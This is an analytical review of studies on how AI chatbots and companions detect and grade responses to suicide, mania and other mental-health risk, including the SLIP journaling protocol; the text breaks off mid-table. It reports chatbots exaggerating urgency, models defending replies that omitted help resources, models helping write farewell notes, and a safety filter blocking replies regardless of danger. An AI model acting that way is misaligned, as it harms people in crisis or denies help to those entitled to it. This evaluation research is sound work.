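An AI companion can miss a sign of risk, or detect it and respond too weakly or too strongly. Better detection would help with missed signs, but not with a system that detects a crisis and then offers breathing exercises. Making the system more cautious would probably reduce weak responses and increase excessive ones.

A single safety score can hide which kind of error a chatbot makes. A chatbot that misses a tenth of crises may get the same score as one that detects every crisis but omits the crisis line in a tenth of them, though the two need quite different fixes.

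### Too urgent in the middle

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that distinguishes weak responses from excessive ones. The test used 112 invented cases in 28 sets of four. The cases in each set involved the same kind of problem, such as depression with a risk of self-neglect, and differed only in urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a message from the patient or from someone who knew them.

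In March 2026 the researchers sent the messages to 15 chatbots from eight companies and asked for one of four levels of urgency.

| Correct level | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46.2% | 53.8% | Not possible |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.4% | Not possible | 5.5% |

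The chatbots gave too low a level in 23 of 415 emergency trials, each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but they justified the delay by pointing out that the person had no active suicidal intent, was not violent, or lacked some other textbook sign of an emergency. Most of these errors were therefore failures to respond strongly enough, which better detection of distress would not have fixed.

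Excessive urgency was far more common, accounting for 763 of the 786 wrong answers. Four chatbots got every one-week case wrong. Almost 95% of the errors were off by only one level. Telling one person to see somebody in two days instead of seven is a fairly small mistake, but a companion that referred most of its one-week cases as urgent could overload the service that received them, as assessors overloaded step 3 in the service that Boyd and colleagues studied.

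Clinicians also had more trouble agreeing on the two middle levels than on routine care and emergencies. Fifty clinicians rated the cases, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. A reasonable clinician might therefore share some of the judgments counted as chatbot errors. But the chatbots still did worst on one-week cases when Weilnhammer and colleagues counted only cases on which at least 75% of clinicians agreed.

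The chatbots were fairly good at ranking cases by urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels, which is encouraging for anyone designing a graded response. If a chatbot consistently answers "within 48 hours" for cases that can wait a week, a developer can relabel its answers without changing the chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a relabelling rule for each chatbot and applied it to new messages that GPT-5.4 had written about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots recognised just as many emergencies as before, but nobody has shown that the rules would work on new cases.

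The rules would also need checking whenever the model changed. Overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points between an older and a newer Gemini Pro model, but fell by 5.4 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet. The thresholds in a companion built on another company's model could therefore shift overnight, whereas a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 stays the same when a clinic hires new staff.

The chatbots' own confidence ratings would not identify doubtful cases for a developer to send to a human reviewer. About 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies the chatbots under-rated.

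These results are probably close to a best case for noticing risk. Every message contained all the facts needed to choose a level, and the typical message was 564 words long, whereas few people in distress write in such detail. Weilnhammer and colleagues also contrast their results with a test of ChatGPT Health, a medical version of ChatGPT, on 60 clinician-written cases, few of them psychiatric. ChatGPT Health gave too low a level in 51.6% of emergencies. The chatbots in the psychiatric test did far better, so one product's results may not apply to another.

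A UK AI Security Institute grant paid for the study. Microsoft, which makes the Copilot assistant, paid for the clinicians' ratings, and two of the researchers work for Microsoft and own its stock. The study did not test Copilot.

An earlier study, led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND, found a similar weakness in the middle of the risk range. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, spanning five levels of risk, 100 times each. None of the chatbots gave a direct answer to a very high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones. But the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly between high-risk and very low-risk questions.

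In effect, each chatbot had one threshold where the experts had four, and its position varied between chatbots. The odds that Claude would answer directly were about twice those for ChatGPT, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* reports that when chatbots declined to answer, they often gave general advice to talk to a friend or a professional, or to call a hotline. That may be the right response to a dangerous question, but it is excessive for somebody who wants a list of online resources to help a suicidal friend.

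McBain's results are weaker evidence about graded responses than the triage test, because answering a question is not quite the same as choosing a level of help. Both suggest that the chatbots mostly handle the extremes well but do less well at the intermediate levels, which a graded response needs.

### Noticing a crisis and doing too little

Chatbots in the triage test were asked for a level of urgency. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot has to find out how serious the situation is without being asked, and then respond usefully. Responses that are too weak are much more common in these conversations.

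Spring Health, a company that provides mental health care through employers, built an open-source test of this called VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health). One language model plays a user who may be suicidal, the chatbot under test replies, and a second model judges the conversation. The judge gives a rating on each of five dimensions:

- whether the chatbot detects potential risk
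- whether it confirms the risk by asking about it
- whether it guides the user to human care
- whether the conversation is supportive
- whether the chatbot keeps to the limits of what an AI should do

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and used GPT-4o as a judge to rate them. They checked the judge's ratings against those of clinicians. The judge found no conversation in which a chatbot failed to detect risk in a way that could seriously harm the user. In 45 of the 90, however, the chatbot never properly asked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In 50, it failed badly at guiding the user to human care, most often because it did not suggest both mental health services and a trusted person. In 11, it did not give a valid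 round-the-clock crisis contact.

Failing to ask is a particular problem for a graded response, which depends on knowing how serious the risk is. "I don't see the point any more" can come from someone with a plan or from someone who has had a terrible week. A system that doesn't ask must either guess or, like the expert panel, give everyone the same response.

Six clinicians rated the conversations, with three rating each one. Their agreement with one another was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. Both scores are good, but all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the same scoring guide. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the rating scale. The judge also missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians'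 ratings of potential harm, depending on which model was used, so a developer who relied on the judge alone would underestimate some failures.

More recent research supports this. In October 2026, the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. The research it covered was probably *DistressBench*, a benchmark that Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI released that month with matching results. Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers.

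DistressBench consists of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and listed what a good reply to each conversation should contain. A language model drafted most of these lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the draft items and added many of their own. Rein and colleagues then tested 25 models three times each, and a panel of three language models marked the final replies.

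In 35.3% of conversations where a model had met every requirement for recognising the crisis, its reply still left out at least one thing the clinicians wanted it to say about getting help, such as a particular crisis service or safety step. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

The 35.3% figure sounds worse than it is. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. In some of the longer conversations, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of the final reply, the only one the panel marked. "Often fail to refer" is therefore too strong a summary of DistressBench. The models usually referred people, but their advice was incomplete or too general.

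A lack of ability also does not easily explain the missing items. Rein and colleagues took replies that had missed a requirement and showed each model an alternative that met it. The models mostly preferred their own replies, even though they could usually identify the alternative that met the requirement once they were told what the requirement was. When the missing requirement concerned getting help, they explicitly defended the omission in 39.4% of cases. A developer might therefore get further by specifying what each level of response must include than by improving detection. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the models or the clinicians were right, and a model's preference between two finished replies doesn't explain why it originally left something out.

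They also found that scores barely changed with the stage of the crisis, from 70.0% of requirements met when users were planning harm to 71.9% when they were acting on it. They interpret this as a failure to improve as urgency rises. That reading is too harsh, because clinicians wrote separate requirements for each conversation, so a model that gave stronger help to people in greater danger could also score about the same at each stage.

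More worryingly, one model returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalating distress but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so whatever threshold it used had little to do with how much danger the user was in.

### Signs that users don't spell out

Missed signs look rare in tests where the user eventually says something plain. They become more common when the user doesn't.

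The company Mpathic ran 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, with the help of 50 licensed clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies.

All the models did less well in Mpathic's separate test on eating disorders, where the users sometimes presented their behaviour as dieting, discipline or fitness. Such conversations are hard for any system that starts by sorting them into topics. The expert panel wanted eating disorders to trigger a referral, but a companion that classifies the conversation as fitness won't make one, and may even congratulate the user.

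Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested how chatbots respond to teenagers and found that they failed to connect several signs of a mental health crisis, a problem it called "missed breadcrumbs". The chatbots focused on medical explanations or side issues, and kept giving general advice when they should have urged the user to get professional help. In the triage test, by contrast, the chatbots received all the signs in a single message and rarely underrated an emergency. Much of the difficulty in noticing risk may lie in collecting the evidence, which becomes harder as conversations grow longer.

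The simulated users in VERA-MH may make suicide risk look easier to notice than it is. Bentley and colleagues instructed some of them to be guarded about suicidal thoughts and others to be open. When clinicians read the conversations, their ratings of how much the user had disclosed matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. In about half of the mismatches, they rated the user as more open than intended. If some of the guarded users disclosed more than they were meant to, the absence of serious detection failures is weaker evidence that chatbots can notice risk in guarded people.

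Recognising a crisis is also hard to score. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed with each other less about this than about any of the other six dimensions. They differed over whether a reply has to name the user's distress or can show recognition in some other way. A kind reply that gives a crisis number but doesn't say "you sound suicidal" may lose marks even if the model detected the crisis. Some failures are still clear. Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest-scoring of the 25 models, met only 20.2% of the requirements for recognition, compared with 82.5% for the typical model.

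### Two responses in one reply

A graded response assumes the system is at one level at a time. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) describes research in which this assumption did not hold. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and published the results in August 2026. The research covered 77 model versions, according to *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (Jordan News, 2026).

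Transluce measured 14 behaviours. It worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to make its simulated users more realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymous patterns from real conversations, though not the conversations themselves. This gives the simulations a firmer basis than most, but Transluce relied on help from companies whose models it was testing.

Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Replies increasingly suggested seeking support while also providing the material the user had asked for.

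Such a reply would count as a step up in a test that checks only whether a crisis line appears, even though the companion has carried on with the task as if nothing had changed. Higher levels of response therefore need rules about what the system must stop doing as well as what it must add, but the expert panel's scale includes only additions.

Transluce's results still show progress, because the older failure, harmful content with no expression of concern, was worse. Any judgment of chatbots based on models from 2024 or early 2025 will be out of date on this point.

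### What the tests reward

Most of these tests are much better at catching weak responses than excessive ones. Every DistressBench conversation involves suicide or self-harm, so the benchmark cannot measure how often chatbots raise false alarms with people who are merely fed up. Longer replies also tended to score higher. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. They warn that the adjustment may be too severe, because naming a crisis line or making a safety plan makes a reply longer.

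*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the test in which 10 of the 100 simulated users are not at risk. But under the test's scoring guide, seeing risk where there is none is "suboptimal but low potential for harm", the same category as repeating unnecessary safety questions, while missing a real risk has "high potential for harm".

That order of priorities is sensible for a single conversation, but it gives a developer who wants a better score more reason to make the chatbot too cautious than to make it accurate. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to exaggerate urgency the most. When a companion talks to the same person every night, the harm from this excess caution may accumulate.

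VERA-MH also scores each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a chatbot detects that its last three suggestions failed. The expert panel's list has the same gap.

There is less evidence on companion products, and it is less encouraging than the results for the leading general models. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study in which researchers posed as teenagers in trouble. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini did not refer the user to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI did worse on all five measures, including recognising when a human professional was needed. The researchers did not compare either group of chatbots with clinicians.

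A chatbot sold for mental health is not necessarily safer. Scienceline (2026) reports that in a study of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, the mental health products responded inadequately to suicidal messages.

Companies that run AI companions can add safeguards around the model, such as a pop-up with a crisis number or a human reviewer. Belli and colleagues deliberately exclude these and judge only the chatbot's text. A companion could therefore score poorly even if its staff phone the user within minutes, or score well because of a well-written referral to a line that nobody answers.

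## A graded protocol tested in an AI journaling companion

SLIP (Staged Layers of Intervention Protocol) explicitly adapts stepped care to AI companions. Minseo Kim published it in May 2026, with results from a Korean-language journaling companion that uses AI models to analyse people's diary entries.

Kim starts from the premise that a companion can be too cautious as well as too lax. Someone who writes about a bad day at work and gets a crisis number may write less honestly next time, but a companion that never intervenes may let someone come to harm. SLIP is meant to have the companion leave most entries alone and respond more strongly when warning signs are stronger or recur. Kim presents it as a way to manage this tension, without claiming to resolve it, and calls the findings preliminary.

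### Four stages and three responses

SLIP gives every entry one of three responses: none, soft or hard. A hard response shows crisis resources, and a soft one is a milder intervention that doesn't show them. The system selects the response in four stages.

| Stage | What the system uses | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Affect intensity and narrative dynamism, each scored from 1 to 5 | Rules turn the two scores into a starting response |
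| Warning tags | Worrying signals in the entry | Can raise the response |
| Release | A second model's reading of the flagged entry | Can remove the flag |
| Seven-day check | Flags from the past week | Can raise the response; three flagged days in a row should make it hard |

Affect intensity is the strength of feeling in an entry. Narrative dynamism is, roughly, how much movement the writer's story has. Neither measures illness, and an entry about a wedding or a bereavement could score 5 for intensity. If both scores are whole numbers, there are only 25 possible combinations, so some entries with very different meanings will get the same pair of scores.

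The tags are meant to supply some of the missing meaning. They come from a list called ETHICS (Emergent Taxonomy for Human-AI Interaction Context Signals), which Kim describes as "signals not labels". For example, a tag might record that someone slept for two hours without concluding that they are manic. This restriction is sensible because a journaling companion isn't qualified to diagnose anyone.

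### One diary entry

Suppose Ruth, the invented patient from the English service, keeps such a diary. The evening before she misses her fourth session, she writes, "The activity sheet is still blank. I told Dina I was ill again. They'd all get on fine without me." The system also flagged her entries from the two previous evenings. The scores and decisions below are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Response so far |
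|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The entry gets 3 for affect intensity and 2 for narrative dynamism, which the rules treat as an ordinary low day | None |
| Warning tags | The last sentence gets a tag for hopelessness | Soft |
| Release | The second model finds no reason to remove the flag | Soft |
| Seven-day check | This is the third flagged day in a row | Hard |

The stages work well together here. The tag catches a sentence that the scores missed, and the seven-day check treats a third bad evening differently from a first. Ruth sees crisis resources on a day when her scores alone would not have triggered a response.

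But this result depends on how the second model interprets one remark. If it interprets "they'd all get on fine without me" as a complaint about work, it removes the flag and Ruth gets no response. If removed flags don't count towards a run, the check then can't produce a hard response until she has three more flagged days in a row.

The release stage is also in tension with NHS England's advice not to treat a reassuring answer as proof of safety, because in SLIP a reassuring second reading can cancel a worrying first one. The stage is useful because tags will sometimes flag harmless text, and a person or system has to catch those errors. But unlike a case in supervision, a released diary entry has no fixed date for another review.

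Whether the stage does more good than harm depends on how many released flags were real warnings. A clinician would have to read a sample of the released entries to estimate that number.

### Ten users and five invented diarists

Kim's real-world data consist of 68 analyses of diary entries from 10 users over 10 weeks. Interventions were enabled for 36 of the analyses. The system gave no response in 32 of those, a soft response in four and a hard response in none.

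This shows that SLIP did not overwhelm its users with warnings, but not that it was right when it gave no warning. Kim leaves clinical evaluation to future work, so we don't know how the ten users were actually doing. None of them received a hard response while interventions were enabled, so the top level has not been tested with real people. Even a response given to one entry in 20 would be absent from 36 entries about 16% of the time.

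The data also provide little evidence about the seven-day check. If all ten users were active throughout, they wrote an average of one entry every ten days. A rule that needs flags on three consecutive days could hardly ever be triggered at that rate, although one or two users may have written most of the entries. People who are getting worse may also write less, and days without entries can't add to a run of flags.

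To test more serious situations, Kim used 91 AI-generated entries from five fictional people with different patterns of behaviour and risk. One was in "flow", psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete, energetic absorption in an activity. The system never intervened with this person, so it did not mistake enthusiasm for illness. It generally escalated its responses to the fictional people in crisis, as Kim expected.

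Starting with invented entries is reasonable, because testing should not wait until ten real users have had a crisis. But a language model asked to write as a distressed person may state the distress more plainly than a real diarist would, as VERA-MH's simulated users sometimes did even when they were meant to be guarded. Real diarists also use private shorthand and have no reason to explain what they already know.

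### Eight days without a response

The most useful result is SLIP's failure to respond to one persona's entries, which for eight consecutive days described little sleep, heavy spending, grandiose plans and stopped medication. SLIP responded only after the persona's mood had crashed.

The scores measured intensity, and the mood was positive, so nothing in them looked like distress. The later stages could not correct this, because the original tags did not raise the response and the release stage can remove a flag but not add one. The seven-day check therefore had no flags to count, even though the episode lasted more than seven days.

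This is a weakness in SLIP's structure as well as in its scores. The seven-day check reviews the system's earlier decisions without reassessing the week's entries as a whole. A supervisor who reviews the whole caseload may notice that the practitioner has been wrong all month, but SLIP has no equivalent check for a user it has never flagged.

Kim traces the failure to a conflict between safety and the design principle "do not pathologize", which means the companion should not treat ordinary experience as illness. The entry "I was up until four working on the business plan and I've never felt so clear" shows the conflict, because it could come from someone in flow or someone in a manic episode, and even a careful reader couldn't tell which from that entry alone. The reader would need to know from the surrounding days how many short nights there have been, how much money the person has spent,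 and whether this is normal for them.

Clinical guidance relies on that kind of evidence. In England, NICE's *Quality statement 1* recommends offering a specialist assessment to adults who go to primary care with symptoms of depression and have had overactivity or disinhibited behaviour lasting four days or more. Its examples of such behaviour include a reduced need for sleep, inflated self-importance and overspending, all of which appear in the persona's diary. The persona had behaved this way for twice the four-day minimum.

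*Bipolar Disorder*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, likewise defines the manic episodes of bipolar I disorder partly by duration. They last at least seven days, for most of the day nearly every day, unless they are severe enough to need hospital care sooner. People having milder episodes, known as hypomania, can feel very good and productive and may not think anything is wrong. A companion that asks such a user "How are you feeling?" will probably get a cheerful answer.

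Doctors miss these episodes too. *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States* cites research in which 76.8% of patients with bipolar disorder were first diagnosed with ordinary depression, and reports an average delay of about six years before the right diagnosis. One reason, according to *Quality and readability of AI-generated information on bipolar disorder*, is that people may mistake hypomania for normal productivity.

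So it would be unfair to judge SLIP against a doctor who always gets this right. But doctors often have less information. According to NIMH, some people seek help only when they are depressed, so the doctor never sees the high period, whereas the journaling companion had a written record of all eight days. NIMH recommends keeping a mood journal to help people recognise their own mood swings.

Waiting for the crash delays help and may also lead to the wrong kind. Anyone who looked only at the entries after the crash would see depression and might suggest getting help for low mood. NICE warns that treating a person with bipolar disorder for depression alone is ineffective and potentially harmful. Crisis resources may still be the right response if the person is in danger. If the companion then encourages the user to see a doctor, it should also suggest mentioning the week before the crash,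 since the doctor may not think to ask about it.

One of the warning signs, stopping medication, did not require any judgment about mood. NIMH advises people not to stop medication without talking to their health care provider, so if a user says they have stopped, a companion could ask whether their doctor knows. The question would be reasonable whatever the user's mood, and it doesn't require a diagnosis.

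The same blind spot could appear in other systems that start by classifying emotions. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes Anian, whose first layer of labels includes one for positive feeling or hopefulness. The label's role is "low-risk support", and its example is "I feel better today". The label suits that example, but an elated person who hasn't slept could get it too. Anian would then depend on its other signals to detect the danger.

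### Extra tags and larger models

Kim then added tags for this kind of episode and reran the test with three language models. The least capable model still flagged none of the eight days, while the largest flagged six and the third flagged five.

The zero shows that adding tags was not enough, because the model also had to recognise the signs in the text. The difference between five and six is only one diary entry, which is too little to tell which of the two models is better. Kim wrote the new tags after seeing the failure, so the retest shows that the gap can be narrowed for this fictional person, but not how well the tags would work for another.

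Better detection could have led to more false alarms about happy, busy people, but the largest model raised none in ten flow entries. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that wrongly flagged one such entry in ten would still have about a 35% chance of flagging none of the ten.

Flagging six days out of eight is probably enough for a soft response, since the person may need only one timely question, but it may not lead to a hard response. If the two missed days were the third and the sixth, the flagged days would come in three pairs and the three-day rule would never apply. A rule that counted flagged days within the week, consecutive or not, would avoid this problem.

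Kim prefers looking for patterns across several entries to using ever larger models, mainly because large models cost more and respond more slowly. A stronger reason is that the clinical definitions require an episode to last four or seven days, which no model can establish from one entry.

Another of Kim's planned changes could undo some of this progress. Warning tags produced repeated false alarms, so Kim suggests "sentiment-gated" tag promotion, in which the mood of the entry would help determine whether a tag can raise the response level. If tags can do so only when the mood is negative, the change will block warning tags on the elated days that SLIP originally missed. Tags for lost sleep, spending and stopped medication would need to be exempt from this check.

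### Indirect statements and accidental matches

SLIP also missed suicidal thoughts that writers hinted at but did not state. It raised a false alarm when it matched a short string of Korean characters inside an unrelated expression, just as a search for "die" in English also finds "diet" and "soldier".

String matching is particularly difficult in Korean, an agglutinative language, which builds words by adding a series of endings to a stem. A single verb can take many forms, and a short string may turn up in unrelated text. A longer list of strings would catch more of the true statements but also produce more accidental matches.

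A model that reads the whole sentence should do better on both counts, but models also have trouble with hints. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) tested models on DeepSuiMind, a purpose-built set of indirect statements. The models could handle explicit suicidal content but struggled when the writer only implied it. Explicit warnings made them more sensitive.

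Those models are now old, and the study was mainly in English, so it doesn't show how well a current model would read a Korean diary. A model told to look for hidden suicidal meaning may also find it where there is none. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) warns that models may also miss coded references to beliefs about being persecuted, because they are poor at interpreting metaphor and subtext.

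Kim lists indirect suicidal statements in agglutinative languages as a subject for future work. The score thresholds are also set for Korean-language journaling, and nobody has tested them elsewhere. Translating the app would not be enough to make the thresholds valid for other groups, because people vary in how openly they write about feelings. An intensity score of 4 may be routine for one group of diarists and alarming for another.

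### One hard response where there should be many

One set of results does not seem to fit SLIP's rules. The system flagged about 26 of one persona's 31 entries but gave only one hard response. Three flagged days in a row should trigger a hard response, so if the persona wrote every day, the system should have given many.

The 26 flagged days leave five unflagged ones, which can split the month into at most six runs of flagged days. The first two days of each run do not trigger the rule, so at most 12 days are excluded. The rest are each at least the third flagged day in a row, so the rule should have produced at least 14 hard responses.

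Even if the system restarts its count after every hard response, there should have been at least five hard responses. The figure of 26 is approximate, but that doesn't explain the gap either, because a daily diary with only one hard response could have at most 21 flagged days out of 31, or 22 if the count restarts.

One possible explanation is that the entries were not daily, since someone who writes every other day can never have flags on three consecutive days. The test may also have processed each entry without the history from earlier days. Or the 26 flags may include some that the second model later released. In that case, the release stage must have removed at least four or five flags, and it would be important to know whether those removals were correct. A list of the entries with their dates and the response after each stage would show which explanation is right.

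The discrepancy matters because the seven-day check is the only part of SLIP that follows a person over time. The real users wrote too rarely to test it properly, and the eight high-energy days never reached it because they had no flags. This persona should have been the best test of the rule, but the results suggest the rule either did not run as described or received much less input than the number of flags implies.

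If the rule had run as described, the persona would have seen crisis resources on at least 14 days in a month, or on five if the count restarted. After that many displays, showing the same telephone numbers again is unlikely to add much, and SLIP has no further step.

### What SLIP takes from stepped care

SLIP keeps some of the logic of stepped care. It starts with the lightest response, reassesses the user with every entry, and has a rule for doing more when the signs persist. This three-day rule resembles self-correction. If soft responses on Monday and Tuesday have not helped, Wednesday's response should be stronger.

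But SLIP's scores don't show whether Monday's response helped. They are based on what someone wrote, so a lower score on Tuesday may mean the person feels better, was busy, or has learned which subjects bring up a warning. The rule also counts flagged days the same way whether the user followed Monday's suggestion or never saw it.

An outcome measure would be fairly easy to add. *Applying and Evaluating Large Language Models in Mental Health Care* (2024), a review, describes a four-week field study of another AI journaling tool, MindfulDiary. The researchers used the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 with 28 participants who had major depressive disorder. SLIP's users could fill in the same questionnaires every couple of weeks. Kim could then check whether people with many flagged entries were more depressed or anxious than other users, and whether their scores improved after an intervention.

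The questionnaires would not have solved the problem of the eight high-energy days, because someone who feels wonderful may score very low on the PHQ-9. A companion would need separate questions about sleep, activity and spending, preferably asked often enough to show a change from the person's usual pattern.

SLIP also lacks a higher step. Ruth's step up brought her a new treatment, whereas a hard response in SLIP gives the user information about where to find help in a crisis. That is reasonable in an emergency, but it offers much less to someone who has been miserable for two months and is in no immediate danger. That person needs treatment, which a crisis line is not designed to provide.

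No clinician assesses users before they start the diary, which may have mattered as much as the thresholds in the case of the eight high-energy days. Unlike NHS Talking Therapies, a journaling companion takes anyone who signs up, including people with bipolar disorder. It could at least ask new users whether they have had a manic episode or take medication for their mood. If they say yes, it could respond sooner when they lose sleep or stop their medication. This would be a simple form of stratified care, using information that users might never write in the diary.

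Kim recognises some of these gaps, and recommends that any wider deployment include monitoring, openness with users and escalation pathways. A reviewer who saw only flagged entries would have missed all eight high-energy days, because SLIP flagged none of them. Someone would also need to read a sample of unflagged diaries, several days at a time. Users would have to know about this and agree to it, since many people write things in a diary because nobody else will read them. Kim plans to study whether graduated intervention feels like safety or surveillance to users.

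### Diaries and live chat

SLIP is easier to run on a diary than in a live chat. The system reads a finished entry, which may cover a whole day, and a minute's delay does little harm in most cases. A chat companion has to respond within seconds to messages as short as "whatever". Running several stages and a second model on every message would add cost and delay, which already worry Kim in the diary version.

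It also becomes unclear what counts as a flagged day. Someone might send a companion 80 messages in an evening, one of which gets a warning tag. If one flagged message is enough to flag the day, people who talk a lot will reach three flagged days in a row much sooner than equally well people who talk little. If the system averages over the evening instead, a single serious message may not raise the average enough to flag the day.

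Chat does have one clear advantage, because the companion can ask right away what the user meant. Ruth's sentence about everyone getting on fine without her calls for that question, and her answer may be more useful than anything a second model could infer from rereading the sentence.

But the companion's replies also affect what the user says next. Kim's fictional diarists wrote their eight days of grandiose plans without any encouragement. In a live chat, a companion might have praised the business idea on the first night and helped write the plan on the second. By the third, the messages the system checked for signs of risk would partly be a response to the companion's praise and help.

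## What goes wrong over long conversations

In a live chat, danger can emerge over many messages, and the companion's own replies may add to it. A system with thresholds has to decide at which message to respond, and allow that its earlier replies may have made the user worse. Researchers have studied both problems mostly with simulated users. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is a rare exception that audits 20,000 real conversations with one company's chatbot.

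### A safety layer that reads the whole conversation

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes how a safety layer built by the health care company Sword Health runs alongside a chatbot and changes its replies when a user seems to be at risk.

A small classifier reads each new message and the whole conversation before it, then labels the message as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk of harm to others. Its designers tuned it to miss as few risks as possible, so it also flags some harmless messages. A larger model then checks each flag against a written policy and drops those that come from figures of speech, or from past events with no current danger. If it confirms the risk, the system adds a protocol to the chatbot's instructions before the chatbot replies. The protocol tells the chatbot to acknowledge what the user said, ask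 a question if the danger is unclear, and otherwise recommend suitable help.

The first two parts resemble SLIP's tags and release stage, but SLIP has no equivalent of the protocol, which changes what the chatbot says next.

To test the layer, a language model played 200 patients, based on real accounts of mental health problems, in conversations with GPT-5-chat and the open-source model Qwen3.5-27B. Each conversation ran normally until the layer first confirmed a risk, then split into two branches with the same history, one where the chatbot got the protocol and one where it didn't. Five licensed psychologists rated the resulting 662 transcripts without knowing that the study compared two conditions.

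| Response to risk | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with the layer | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen3.5-27B with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| Missing or dismissive | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Without the layer, both chatbots nearly always reacted to the danger in some way, but often too weakly. The same pattern appeared in DistressBench, and telling the chatbot what to include seems to fix much of it. Some of the gain comes from the scoring, because the psychologists followed a guide that had them give credit for safety questions, crisis resources and follow-up, which are much the same things the protocol requires. The psychologists also agreed only moderately about which responses were appropriate.

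The comparison leaves out any danger the layer missed, because those conversations never split. No one rated the chatbot's replies after false alarms, which the layer raised in about 15% of the safe conversations. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, which paid the tenth a fee.

### No single moment of onset

The layer was good at telling risky conversations from safe ones. It flagged 92% of the conversations in which at least one psychologist saw a risk (its sensitivity) and left 85% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It did much worse on individual turns, where its sensitivity was only 57%.

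Many of those errors were delays. Among 264 risky conversations, the layer first flagged risk at the same turn as the psychologists in 146, one turn later in 37, and two or more turns later in 55. It was early in five and never flagged risk in the other 21. With a two-turn delay, the chatbot writes two replies to someone at risk without any special guidance, and half of these conversations lasted 13 turns or fewer.

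However, the psychologists also disagreed with each other about when the risk began. In conversations where more than one of them saw a risk, they placed its onset at the same turn 61.3% of the time and more than one turn apart 25.4% of the time. Areias and colleagues timed the layer against the earliest turn that any psychologist flagged, so it would often have looked late even if it had matched a typical panel member.

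Suppose Ruth tells an AI companion at turn 3 that she has cancelled on her friends again, at turn 6 that they would all get on fine without her, and at turn 9 that she has started giving her things away. One careful reader would worry at turn 6, while another would wait for turn 9. A system with a single alarm has to be set for one or the other. A graded system can ask Ruth what she means at turn 6 and bring in stronger help at turn 9, or sooner if her answer is worrying. This is a good argument for graded responses, provided the first step is mild enough that a false alarm does little harm.

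The disagreement also depends on the type of danger. When Areias and colleagues counted a risk only if most of the psychologists saw it, the results for self-harm hardly changed, but the share of correct alarms about harm to others fell from 84% to 55%.

Chatbots without a separate safety layer can have trouble connecting scattered signs of risk. For *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote eight series of five messages in which a user's suicide risk gradually became clear. They gave each series to ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao in three ways, then checked whether the chatbot recommended suitable help in time.

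| What the chatbot received | Suitable help in time |
|---|---|
| Only the latest message | 10 of 24 |
| An ordinary continuous chat | 12 of 24 |
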